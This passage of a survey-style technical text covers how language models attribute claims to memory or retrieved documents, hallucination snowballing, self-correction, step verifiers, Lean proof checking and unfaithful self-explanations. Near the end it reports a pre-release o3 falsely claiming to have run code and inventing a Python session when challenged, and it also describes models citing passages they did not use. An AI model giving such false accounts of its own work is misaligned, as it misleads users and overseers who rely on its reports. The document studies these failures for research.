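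which keeps pushing the model to attempt problems it might solve. At c = 0.8, errors on a mathematics contest fell from 79.1% to 8.9%, while successes fell by only 3.1 percentage points. Those problems all had answers, so the result concerns the model's limits and not its ability to spot a bad question.

A system with a search tool can avoid wrongly rejecting some questions by first looking up any premise it cannot verify on its own.

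## Losing track of where a claim came from: memory or document

After a system has searched for documents, its answer can come from those documents or from the model's memory, and the finished text does not show which.

People have a similar problem with their own memories. *Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) proposes a framework for how people judge where a memory came from and why they get it wrong. On this account, people infer a memory's source from its features, because memories don't usually carry a label such as "dream" or "newspaper". Memories of real events tend to include more sights, sounds and places, while memories of imagined events tend to include more traces of the effort of imagining.

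These features overlap, so people make mistakes. In an encyclopedia article also titled *Source Monitoring*, Johnson and Mitchell write that people who hear "thread", "haystack" and "sharp" may later remember hearing "needle", presumably because they thought of it at the time. They also write that people who hear that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher often remember hearing that he broke it.

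A language model may have read a claim in a document, recalled it from training, inferred it from other claims, or copied it from its own earlier output. Its one advantage over people is that the exact words of the conversation stay in its context. But its weights don't record where each fact came from, and it writes remembered and copied facts the same way.

### When memory and document agree

Suppose a document gives Paris as the capital of France, and a model with that document in its context answers "Paris". The answer matches the document, but the model would have given it anyway. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is named for this situation. When the model's memory and the document lead to the same answer, comparing the answer with the document can't show which one the model used. This is common because search tools often return pages that were also in the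 training data.

Yu and colleagues therefore look inside the model. They run it once with the document and once without, and compare the activations at the last token of the input. For each of a selected set of layers, they compute

s = (h₁ − h₀) · v

where h₁ is the list of activations with the document, h₀ is the list without it, and v is the direction in which this difference varies most across a set of sample passages. A simple classifier then uses the values of s from all the selected layers to predict whether the document was in the model's training data.

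Across nine versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen, the full method had AUROCs from 0.71 to 0.95, averaging 0.84. Methods that use only the probability of the document's text reached at most 0.60. Adding features of the visible answers and token probabilities to the activations barely improved the results.

The classifier predicts whether the model has seen the document before, not whether it relied on memory. A model can take its answer from the text of a document it has seen before, and it can already know facts that appear in a document it hasn't. Yu and colleagues state that their signal cannot establish the source of any individual answer.

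Even the narrower result is uncertain. The "seen" passages came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the "unseen" ones from after February 2018, but developers released all nine models years later and may have trained them on both, so the classifier might partly be detecting the age of the text. The signal fell to chance on MIMIR, another set of Wikipedia passages, with AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to a difference in where the two groups of passages came from, but the signal worked well on a set of books that they also describe as split by origin.

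### Training a probe on known sources

A more direct approach is to train a probe on answers whose source is known. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, produced such answers by leaving the model only one source. If the model could recall a name, they deleted it from a Wikipedia passage, so the model had to use its memory. Otherwise, they left the name in the passage.

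The best probes scored 0.96 on F1, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. Classifiers given only the passages scored 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording revealed part of the answer but not most of it. The probe also reached accuracies of 0.92 to 0.996 on two other sets of questions.

Attribution is difficult when the answer is available from both memory and the passage, as it often is in practice. When Brink and colleagues tested such cases, the probe attributed 87% of the answers to the passage. That may be right, but the experiment included no independent check.

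Using the wrong source also made errors more likely. The risk of error rose by up to about 70% when a model needed its memory but relied on an irrelevant passage, and by about 30% when it needed a passage but relied on memory. Many answers from the right source were still wrong, so checking the source cannot replace checking the answer.

### A document that changes after training

If a model answers from memory instead of from the document, a correct answer can become wrong when the document changes. Suppose a shop's returns page allowed 30 days when developers trained a model. A customer asks about returns, the system adds the page, which still says 30 days, to the context, and the model answers "30 days" and cites the page. The answer is correct whether the model read the number or remembered it.

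The shop then shortens the period to 14 days. If the model reads the page, it now answers "14 days", but if it relies on memory, it still answers "30 days" and may still cite the page. A test before the change would not have revealed the problem.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took answers containing a number, usually a year, that also appeared in the retrieved passages. They replaced it with a false number throughout the passages and asked the model again. If the model gave the false number, it had used the passages, and if it repeated the original, it had used its memory.

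The share of answers from memory rose from 1.2% in the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) to 13.3% in the largest (14 billion), and was 15.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. These figures depend on the size of the change. Qwen2.5-7B kept the old year in 4.6% of cases when the new one was two to five years away, and in 16.3% when it was more than a century away. Small changes are probably more like ordinary updates.

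The four larger models tested cited a passage for 89–100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as for claims they took from the passages. A reader therefore cannot tell the two kinds of claim apart by checking for a citation.

In about a quarter of all cases, Qwen2.5-14B gave a more useful answer, which included the number in the passage, the number from its memory, and an objection that the passage seemed wrong. With the returns page, the objection would be mistaken, but the customer would at least see the conflict.

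Abbas and colleagues also tested whether an internal signal could identify which answers came from memory, without using a second, edited document. The best signals compared the model's probabilities at the disputed number with and without the passages, and had an average AUROC of 0.79. But they mostly measured whether the model already knew the number. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original number without any passages for 220 of the claims, yet it followed the edited passages for 191 of those. Even at the best setting, no more than 45% of the claims flagged as coming from memory actually did.

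### Asking the model for its source

*Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) investigated what determines a model's reply when a user asks where its answer came from. In the experiment, a model that answered "Paris" after reading a sentence about France's capital reported the document as its source. After reading an unrelated sentence, it gave the same answer but reported its own knowledge as the source.

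As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token in a key-value cache, which it uses to process later tokens. The researchers edited this cache after the model had answered but before they asked about the source. Replacing the stored document never changed the reported source in any of the four models, even though the models could quote the replacement, so the models were not working out the source by rereading the document.

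The researchers then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored question and answer from one run into the other. The report switched every time. The report therefore depends on something left over from answering the question, as a useful source report would need to.

That leftover information may show only that a relevant document was available, and Afendulev and colleagues do not rule this out. They also kept only the runs in which the original answer and report matched their expectations. The experiment explains how these reports arise but does not measure how often they are true.

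### The user's words or the model's own

A model can also confuse what a user said with what it wrote itself. In psychology, reality monitoring is the human ability to tell perceived events from imagined ones. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a test of this ability for six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families.

The test uses pairs of words. In some pairs, the user supplies both words and the model copies the second. In others, the user supplies only the first and the model makes up the second. The model then labels each second word as the user's or its own.

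In the first experiment, this question came either in the same message as the pair or a few turns later. In the second, the models completed a block of 10 or 20 pairs before any source questions. Half of these runs included feedback on whether each response was correct.

| When the source question came | Supplied words identified | Self-generated words identified |
|---|---|---|
| With the pair or a few turns later | From about chance to 100%, depending on the model | 100% |
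| After a block of pairs, no feedback | 76% on average | 38% on average |
| After a block of pairs, with feedback | 57% on average | 57% on average |

In the first experiment, failure to copy the supplied word was the strongest predictor of a source error. Gemma 3 12B miscopied 63% of the supplied words when everything was in one message, but it identified the source of every word it correctly copied. Some of these errors are not really failures of source monitoring, because if the user supplies "lamp" and the model writes "chair", then "chair" did come from the model.

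Miscopying does not explain all the source errors. When the same model received the tasks in separate turns, it miscopied only 10% of the words, but it identified the source of only 54% of those it copied correctly. In the second experiment, accuracy on correctly copied words was no longer close to 100%. Without feedback, the models identified 79% of correctly copied words as supplied, against 68% of miscopied ones. With feedback, they did slightly worse on the correctly copied words.

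The 76% figure also overstates how well the models did. Without feedback, most of them could barely distinguish the two sources and tended to say that a word came from the user. Llama 3.3 70B was the clear exception. In the shorter test, feedback improved Llama's judgments but also made it tend to be more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones. The same feedback made Gemma 3 12B reverse its answers and do worse than chance.

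Larger models generally did better in the first experiment, but not always. Llama 4 has the most parameters of the six models but uses only some of them for each token, and it performed no better than smaller models on several measures. Ranjan and colleagues suggest that the number of parameters used for each token matters more than the total, but six models from two families are too few to establish this.

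The same mistake could do harm in ordinary conversation, even though conversation is very different from lists of word pairs. For example, a model might guess a customer's delivery date and later treat the guess as something the customer said. If the guess is wrong, the model is then using its own error as evidence.

### What citations and quotations can establish

A system can also record the source of each claim as it writes. This record might contain the document, its version, the relevant passage and an exact quotation. Ordinary software can then check that the quotation appears in the document, without relying on the model's judgment.

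Such a record shows that a source exists for the claim, but not that the model used it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful if the model also relied on the document. They found that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. One possible reason, reported in *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026), is that a model can choose a citation through a separate process that runs alongside the one producing the answer.

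Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, show that adding a few words to a passage can change which source a model cites. Their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. When they added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a passage about a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon passage, although the article was still available.

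Planted words like these changed the citation for 9–15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and for 3% on a set of web questions. Khan and Bhuyan conclude that about one in seven citations on the Wikipedia questions is unfaithful. But the test measures how easily planted words mislead a model, and the model may miscite unaltered passages at a different rate. Three models trained to search and answer correctly did no better than the model they started from.

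Many systems use a second model to check whether the cited passage supports the claim. In the changed-number experiment by Abbas and colleagues, such a checker did no better than chance at identifying answers from memory, even though the edited passages contradicted the remembered numbers. Abbas and colleagues argue that support checks are bound to fail because a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. That is true when memory and document agree, but it doesn't explain the checker's failure in this experiment.

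A much simpler check would have worked better: flagging any answer whose exact number doesn't appear in the cited passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, this would have flagged all 35 cited answers that came from memory and only about 13 (3.5%) of the 373 that came from the passages. It would also catch an answer of "30 days" that cites a page saying "14 days", unless the page still mentioned the old 30-day period somewhere.

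| Check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match of a quotation or number | The cited version of the document contains it | Whether the model used it, whether it supports the whole claim, and whether the document is right |
| Support check by a second model | The passage seems to back the claim | Which source the model used when both agree, and some direct contradictions |
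| Internal signal | The model probably knew the answer already | Whether it used that knowledge this time |
| Changed document | Whether the answer changes with the document | Claims with no single detail to replace |

Exact matching takes little enough computation to run on every answer that contains a quotation or number. Changing the document requires the model to answer a second time, so that check is more practical before release, when testers can use it to find which kinds of question the model tends to answer from memory.

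A system can separate the user's words from the model's without asking the model, because the software already records whether each message came from the user, a search or the model. It can label a claim with its source and keep the label when the model copies the claim into a summary or its notes. Recall and inference both happen inside the model, so the label can't be used to tell them apart. The system should therefore treat both kinds of claim as unsupported until it finds outside evidence.

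## Conclusions that do not follow: the prime number experiment and later reasoning checks

A model can have every fact it needs and still make mistakes in reasoning from those facts to an answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed how an early mistake can lead a model to invent evidence for it. They asked GPT-4 whether 9677 is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. It is, but GPT-4 said it is not and claimed that 13 × 745 = 9677. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

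### How one wrong word snowballs

A person can refute the factorization 9677 = 13 × 745 by hand in seconds. The product must end in 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, but 9677 ends in 7. The full product is 9685. Proving that 9677 is prime takes longer. Every composite number has a prime divisor no greater than its square root, which for 9677 is about 98.4, so a person would have to try all 25 primes from 2 to 97.

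In the study, GPT-4 began its answers with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time, before writing out any reasoning. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, did so 98% of the time. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before each token, and Zhang and colleagues argue from complexity theory that this is too little to determine in one step whether a number is prime, at least once the numbers are large enough. The first word is therefore often a guess. It stays in the context, and the text that best fits after "No, 9677 is not prime" is a factorization, even though 9677 is prime.

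The researchers tested this on three sets of 500 questions:

- Is this number prime? (The correct answer was always yes.)
- Did any US senator represent this state and attend this college? (Always no.)
- Given a list of 12 one-way flights, can a traveler get from one city to another? (Always no.)

When a model answered wrongly, the researchers extracted the false claim from its explanation and asked the same model about it in a new session. For example, GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but when asked about Hale alone, it replied that he had attended Bowdoin College.

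| Task | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: false claims it then rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: false claims it then rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes | 68% | 37% | 75% | 93% |
| Senators | 31% | About two-thirds | 87% | 74% |
| Flights | 82% | 97% | 88% | 94% |
| Average | 60% | 67% | 83% | 87% |

The error rates are high partly because every question in a set has the same correct answer, so a model that leans toward the wrong word fails almost every time. "No" was also the right reply to every false claim, so a model that leaned toward "no" would have seemed good at recognizing its mistakes. A lean toward "no" can't explain all of GPT-4's results, though, because it had wrongly answered "yes" to most of the senator and flight questions.

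Asking the models to think step by step before answering cut the average error rate to 9% for ChatGPT and 4% for GPT-4. But GPT-4 still rejected the false claims behind 55 of its 58 remaining errors when it saw them alone, so a mistake partway through the reasoning can snowball too. Current reasoning models write out their reasoning first by default, which removes the most obvious cause, answering before reasoning. Committing early to a poor approach may still reduce accuracy. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, cite an experiment in which it lowered accuracy by nearly 20%, with almost no recovery.

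Snowballing is a form of misapplied knowledge in which the model's own first answer acts as the misleading prompt. As with other misleading prompts, the remedy is to ask the model about a specific claim from that answer in a fresh context.

### Contradictions, bad steps and false premises

A system can check reasoning by looking for statements that contradict each other, for steps that do not follow from earlier ones, or for false premises. Consider this argument:

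1. Every number that ends in 7 is prime.
2. 27 ends in 7.
3. Therefore, 27 is prime.

The statements here are consistent with each other, and the conclusion follows from the first two lines. The conclusion is still false, because 27 = 3 × 9. The error is in the first premise, and someone who checks only whether the argument is consistent and valid will not find it.

| Argument | Free of contradiction? | Does the conclusion follow? | Are the premises true? |
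|---|---|---|---|
| Every number that ends in 7 is prime, and 27 ends in 7, so 27 is prime | Yes | Yes | No |
| 13 × 745 = 9677, so 9677 is not prime | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every prime above 2 is odd, and 9677 is odd, so 9677 is prime | Yes | No | Yes |
| 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 = 9677, so 13 divides a prime number | No | Yes | No |

GPT-4's snowballed answer is in the second row. If the factorization were correct, 9677 would not be prime, so the reasoning is valid and only the arithmetic is wrong. In the third row, every statement is true, including the conclusion, but the reasoning is invalid because the same step would also lead to the conclusion that 9 is prime. A test that grades only final answers would miss this error. The last row contains a contradiction, which shows that something is wrong but not which statement to give up.

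True premises and valid steps together guarantee a true conclusion, and freedom from contradiction guarantees very little.

### How small errors add up

Long arguments need very reliable steps. If each step has a 98% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that all n steps are right is

P = 0.98ⁿ

This gives an 82% chance of getting through 10 steps without an error, 55% for 30 and 13% for 100. For a 95% chance over 30 steps, each step has to be about 99.8% reliable.

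Real errors are not independent. When one mistake causes others, errors cluster in some arguments and more of the other arguments have none. At the same average error rate, the chance of a sound 30-step argument could therefore be higher than 55%. A model may also correct some of its mistakes. If it corrected four out of five without introducing new ones, each step would be 99.6% reliable and the chance of a sound 30-step argument would rise to 89%.

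A checker's false alarms add up over many steps in the same way. A checker that wrongly flags 2% of sound steps will flag at least one step in 45% of sound 30-step arguments.

### A second look without new information

The simplest way to catch a bad step is to ask the model to review its work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), models answered a question, looked for problems in the answer, and answered again. On grade-school math problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. Llama 2's fell from 62% to 36.5%. These tests used only 200 questions, so GPT-4's total drop amounts to 13 answers, but accuracy fell in almost every comparison in the study.

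Huang and colleagues found that some earlier researchers who reported gains from self-correction had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop, so it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. With that help, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5%. Having several copies of a model criticize each other also worked less well than a majority vote. Three copies of ChatGPT reached 83% after two rounds of debate, while a vote over nine answers, the same number used in the debate, reached 88.2%.

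Whether a review helps depends on how often the first answer is right. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models with public weights, including some trained to reason. Suppose a model gets a share A of questions right at first. A review repairs a share r of the wrong answers and spoils a share h of the right ones, so accuracy changes by

(1 − A)r − Ah

The review helps only if the model's starting accuracy, A, is below r / (r + h), where r is the share of wrong answers the review corrects and h is the share of right answers it makes wrong. Llama 3.1 8B started at 17.4% on the grade-school problems. It corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made 19.1% of its right ones wrong, for a gain of 25.5 points. With the same two rates, a model that started at 90% would lose about 14 points. Llama's starting score is very low for such easy problems, so the review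 may partly have repaired answers that the test's format had cut short or garbled.

Across 82 combinations of model and task, a review lowered accuracy in 39. The reasoning models that Zhang describes in detail changed few right answers to wrong ones. A 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, for example, corrected 48.1% of its errors and made only 4.2% of its right answers wrong, which raised its accuracy by 6.5 points. By the formula, a review with those rates would help any model that starts below about 92% accuracy. Phi-4-reasoning-plus started just above that level and broke roughly even, with 27 corrections and 31 new errors. However, half of its first attempts ran into a length limit, so the result doesn't show how well it could do with a higher limit. Settings also varied between models, so the scores are better for comparing a model with itself than with others.

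### Whose mistake is it?

A failed review can mean that the model is unable to see the error, or that it is able to but does not look. To separate these, Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, showed models the same error in two places. In one version, the user writes that 1 + 1 = 3. In the other, the model's own answer already contains that sentence, and the model continues from there. Tsui then computes

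blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

A value of 0 means the model recovers from the error equally well in both cases, and 1 means it never recovers when the error appears to be its own. The test includes trivial questions like this one, grade-school problems with a planted mistake, and harder solutions containing real errors by other models.

The blind spot averaged 64.5% in 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4% in Claude Sonnet 4. In reasoning models, it was small or negative, meaning that some did slightly better when the error was in their own answer.

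Training data seem to explain much of the difference. Ordinary training sets of model answers rarely contain correction words such as "Wait" or "Hmm", while a typical example in a training set for reasoning models contains dozens. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning examples, most of them not about mathematics, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. Simply adding "Wait" after the error also helped, raising DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 57% to 90%, close to the 91% of its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. Every answer in this test contained an error, though, so the result doesn't show how many correct answers would become wrong if "Wait" were always added.

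Planted errors are also easier to catch than a model's own. When Tsui presented models' naturally occurring mistakes as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8%, far below the 67% and 87% in the snowballing study. Besides using different models and tasks, Zhang and colleagues asked directly about a false claim they had already found, while Tsui's models had to find the mistake inside a longer answer.

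### Checking one step at a time

A step-level verifier is a model that reads a solution and judges each step. An instruction in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) tells the model to read from the beginning, check that each claim is correct and follows from the earlier ones, and stop at the first error or unjustified leap. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tests a variant that rewrites the proof as separate modules and checks them one by one.

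The main obstacle to training a verifier is labeling every step of thousands of proofs. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) used Lean, a programming language whose software can check mathematical proofs. A model wrote each step of a proof in both ordinary language and Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version worked. The researchers labeled the first step that failed in Lean, and every step after it, "incorrect". A second model removed failures that came only from Lean's syntax. This produced 152,005 labeled steps without human labeling.

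The researchers trained a small Qwen3 model on these labels and compared it with current commercial models on several tests. LeanPRM-Bench consists of 200 proofs made the same way as the training data, and a verifier gets credit for a proof only if it labels every step correctly. The other two columns show balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of flawed proofs rejected. Random guessing would average 50%. *Hard2Verify* (2025) contains 200 proofs by leading models at the time, and IMO-GradingBench contains attempts at olympiad problems.

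| Verifier | LeanPRM-Bench | *Hard2Verify* | IMO-GradingBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2% | 37.1% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on human labels | 60.3% | 63.1% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on Lean labels | 74.7% | 72.8% | 66.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3% | 81.0% | 81.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3% | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3% | 85.5% | 83.2% |

A verifier that is 85% accurate can still accept many flawed proofs. About 30% of the proofs in IMO-GradingBench are fully correct. If a verifier accepts 85% of those and rejects 85% of the rest, then out of 100 proofs it will accept about 26 correct ones and 10 or 11 flawed ones, so nearly three in ten accepted proofs would contain an error.

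Adding more verifiers may not help much. Four commercial models, the three in the table and Claude Sonnet 5, all disagreed with the labels on the same 26 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench. If their errors were independent, they would share about one error. Some of the 26 labels may be wrong. In an audit of the two largest classes of supposed mathematical error, Claude Opus 5 judged 13 of 30 steps sound in each class. But if the labels are right, the models share a blind spot, and a vote among them would approve the faulty proofs.

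### Calculators, code and proof checkers

Tools outside the model avoid this problem because they do not share its tendencies. A short program can show that 9677 is prime by dividing it by every whole number from 2 to 98 and finding a remainder each time. A calculator can show that 13 × 745 does not equal 9677. The model still selects what to compute, so a tool can return a correct result for the wrong calculation. The system should also run the code and record the output itself, because a model may report results from code that it never ran.

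Mathematicians use proof checkers such as Lean for arguments that are more than calculations. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A person or a model writes the definitions, the statement and the proof as code, and a core program called the kernel checks every step. It rejects any step that doesn't follow, however plausible or confident it sounds. A proof that passes rests only on the axioms and definitions.

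The largest example so far is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents to rewrite the proof in Lean. The work took 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues state in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, on the project's website, that Lean's kernel checked every logical step.

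The translation exposed problems in the published proof. Most were minor, such as typographical errors, mistakes in tables and missing conditions, but Axiom counts 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a technical result that the classification needs. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) explains that Axiom found counterexamples to an assertion on which the theorem's 1986 proof depends. The theorem is true, and Axiom proved it in a different way. A correct conclusion had rested partly on a faulty argument for 40 years, and comparing that conclusion with other known results would not have revealed the fault.

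Few everyday answers can be checked this way. Lean could confirm that a conclusion about Senator Hale follows from a premise about where he studied, but confirming the premise requires a historical source.

### What did Lean check?

A proof checker establishes that code proves the statement written in it, but someone still has to check that this is the intended statement. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ. This looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The correct version requires a, b and c to be positive.

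People would notice this mistake because they could not prove the false statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it may be easy to prove and Lean will accept the proof.

Definitions can hide such mistakes. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what Axiom's final statement means, including those of the 26 exceptional groups that fit no general family. According to the Xena post, nobody its writer had met by November 12 claimed to have checked the definitions carefully. The post treats the existence of the proof as the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable because a wrong definition could easily leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

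Sometimes the code proves a different theorem from the one in the paper. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. According to Xena, 290 theorems have code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary, so Lean has not checked the main result. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a paper might assume that the check covers everything.

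A correct Lean proof also does not show that the written argument is correct. An AI system turning a written proof into working code may repair or replace a bad step. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, compared the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down, and found that they do not correspond. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem. Such differences can also be harmless. Asher (2026), in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, found that Anthropic's code proves the right final statement, although some intermediate results differ from those in the papers it draws on. None of the differences turned out to be a mathematical error.

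The checking software can also have faults. In August 2026, developers published an account of a soundness bug in Lean, the kind of bug that can let a false proof through. For ordinary use, such bugs are a much smaller worry than a misstated theorem.

Trying small cases is an easy way to test a formal statement. Entering zeros exposes the mistake in the Fermat example, and a definition of "prime" should accept 7 and reject 1 and 9. A model can run many such tests, but it needs an independent account of what the statement should mean, because a model that misunderstood the original question may write a wrong statement and then choose test cases that agree with it.

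## False accounts of the model's own work: mental arithmetic and code that was never run

When a model explains in ordinary language how it reached an answer, nothing guarantees that the explanation is accurate, even if the answer is right. With a formal proof, by contrast, Lean checks every step.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

In Anthropic's 2025 circuit study, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave the sum of 36 and 59 as 95. When asked how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens.

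The researchers traced the features behind the answer and found two parallel routes. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other route finds the last digit exactly. Features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activate a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. Haiku's explanation is right that 6 and 9 produce the final 5, but the rest describes a method Haiku did not use.

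The same last-digit features are active in other kinds of text. In one citation, Haiku had to predict the year volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared, which is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for 6 + 9 with those for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, which shows that the features help compute the last digit.

Haiku learned to add and learned to explain addition in different ways. Its explanations imitate the people in its training text, who describe carrying, while training shaped the parallel routes it uses to add because they produced correct predictions. Other models may add differently. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, and they propose that the models add by manipulating it.

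### Code that o3 never ran

In April 2025, the research lab Transluce reported on a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. People and AI agents held thousands of conversations with it, and Transluce searched the transcripts for false claims. The model had no tools in these tests, so any claim to have run code was false.

In one conversation, a user asked for a large prime number. The model supplied one and claimed to have tested it with a program. When the user said the number was not prime, the model claimed to have miscopied it from a Python session that had never existed. In another conversation, the model claimed to have run code on a laptop outside ChatGPT.

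One possible cause, Transluce suggested, is that OpenAI's reasoning models lose their earlier reasoning between turns. If a user asks how the model found a number, its context contains the number but not the reasoning that led to it, and the model may then invent a plausible history. The lack of tools in Transluce's tests may also have contributed. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini describes models that use Python and web browsing while they reason, so the same claim, "I ran this in Python", could be true in the released product and false in Transluce's tests.

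The two false accounts need different checks. Running code is an external action, which the software that runs it can record. Haiku's claim to have carried the 1 concerns its internal computation, which leaves no such record, so the researchers had to examine and alter its activations. A system can store written reasoning and confirm what the model wrote, but the text may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

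### Detecting a planted word

Models may still sometimes be able to report on their internal states, even though Haiku's explanation was false. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether they can, using concept injection at Anthropic. This method puts a known concept into a model's activations so that the experimenter can check the model's report against it.

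To find the activation pattern for a word w, Lindsey recorded the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about w" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then added a multiple of this pattern to the activations at one layer, as in the earlier steering experiments. The model was told that researchers might inject a "thought" and was asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and then identified the word correctly. The report had to come first because the model could otherwise have worked out the answer from its own output.

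At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Anthropic's production models reported no injections in 100 trials without one. (With no false alarms in 100 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%.)

To test whether an injection simply makes the model more likely to answer "yes", Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and found no increase in "yes" answers. A revised prompt let the model name a concept whether or not it detected anything, so it didn't have to claim a detection to mention the injected word. Its detection rate was still 18%.

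The ability depended on the prompt. When the model was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 responses suggested it had recognized the injection. Even in successful trials, Lindsey could verify only the detection and the word. The model may have invented its descriptions of how the "thought" felt.

### Did the model mean to write "bread"?

Another experiment in the same study is closer to asking a model about its past actions. Claude read a sentence and gave the first word that came to mind, but Lindsey replaced its response with a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether Claude had meant to write that word, and Claude usually called it an accident.

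Lindsey then injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the replaced response. Claude now often accepted the word as intentional and made up a reason for it. Injecting the pattern after the response had no similar effect. Claude therefore seems to compare the word with what it had been about to write, using information stored from earlier in the conversation.

This could help a model notice that someone has altered its output. But the model can be fooled, since in the experiment a false trace of an intention led it to claim responsibility falsely. The false trace worked best at a layer slightly over halfway through the model, while planted words were easiest to detect about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms, so a model that is good at one may not be good at the other.

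### Introspection or a sense that something is odd

In Lindsey's first experiment, every trial with altered activations was also unusual. A model that detected only that something was odd would get the same score as one that detected the alteration itself. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated these explanations by adding trials in which they prompted the model to be obsessed with a word but did not alter its activations.

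Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B reproduced the original result, with few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But they often reported an injected thought when only the prompt was strange. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues argue that detecting injections is not enough to establish introspection, but they do not conclude that models lack it. They could not test the Claude models from the original study.

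In one kind of test, models learn to predict labels that researchers derive from the models' own activations. Classifiers given only the input predicted these labels as well as the models did. A model can therefore seem to report on its internal state when it is only responding to the question.

Other follow-ups give a mixed picture:

- In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters normally denied that anyone had injected a concept, although its middle layers contained a clear signal of the injection. Adding a document that argued for AI introspection raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%, with only 0.6% more false alarms. The information in its answers about which of nine concepts it had received rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, where perfect identification would give about 3.17 (log₂ 9).
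- *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models detect an intervention much more reliably than they identify it, and that the injection itself can shift answers toward "yes". It also cites a model that learned through training to detect new concepts without false alarms.
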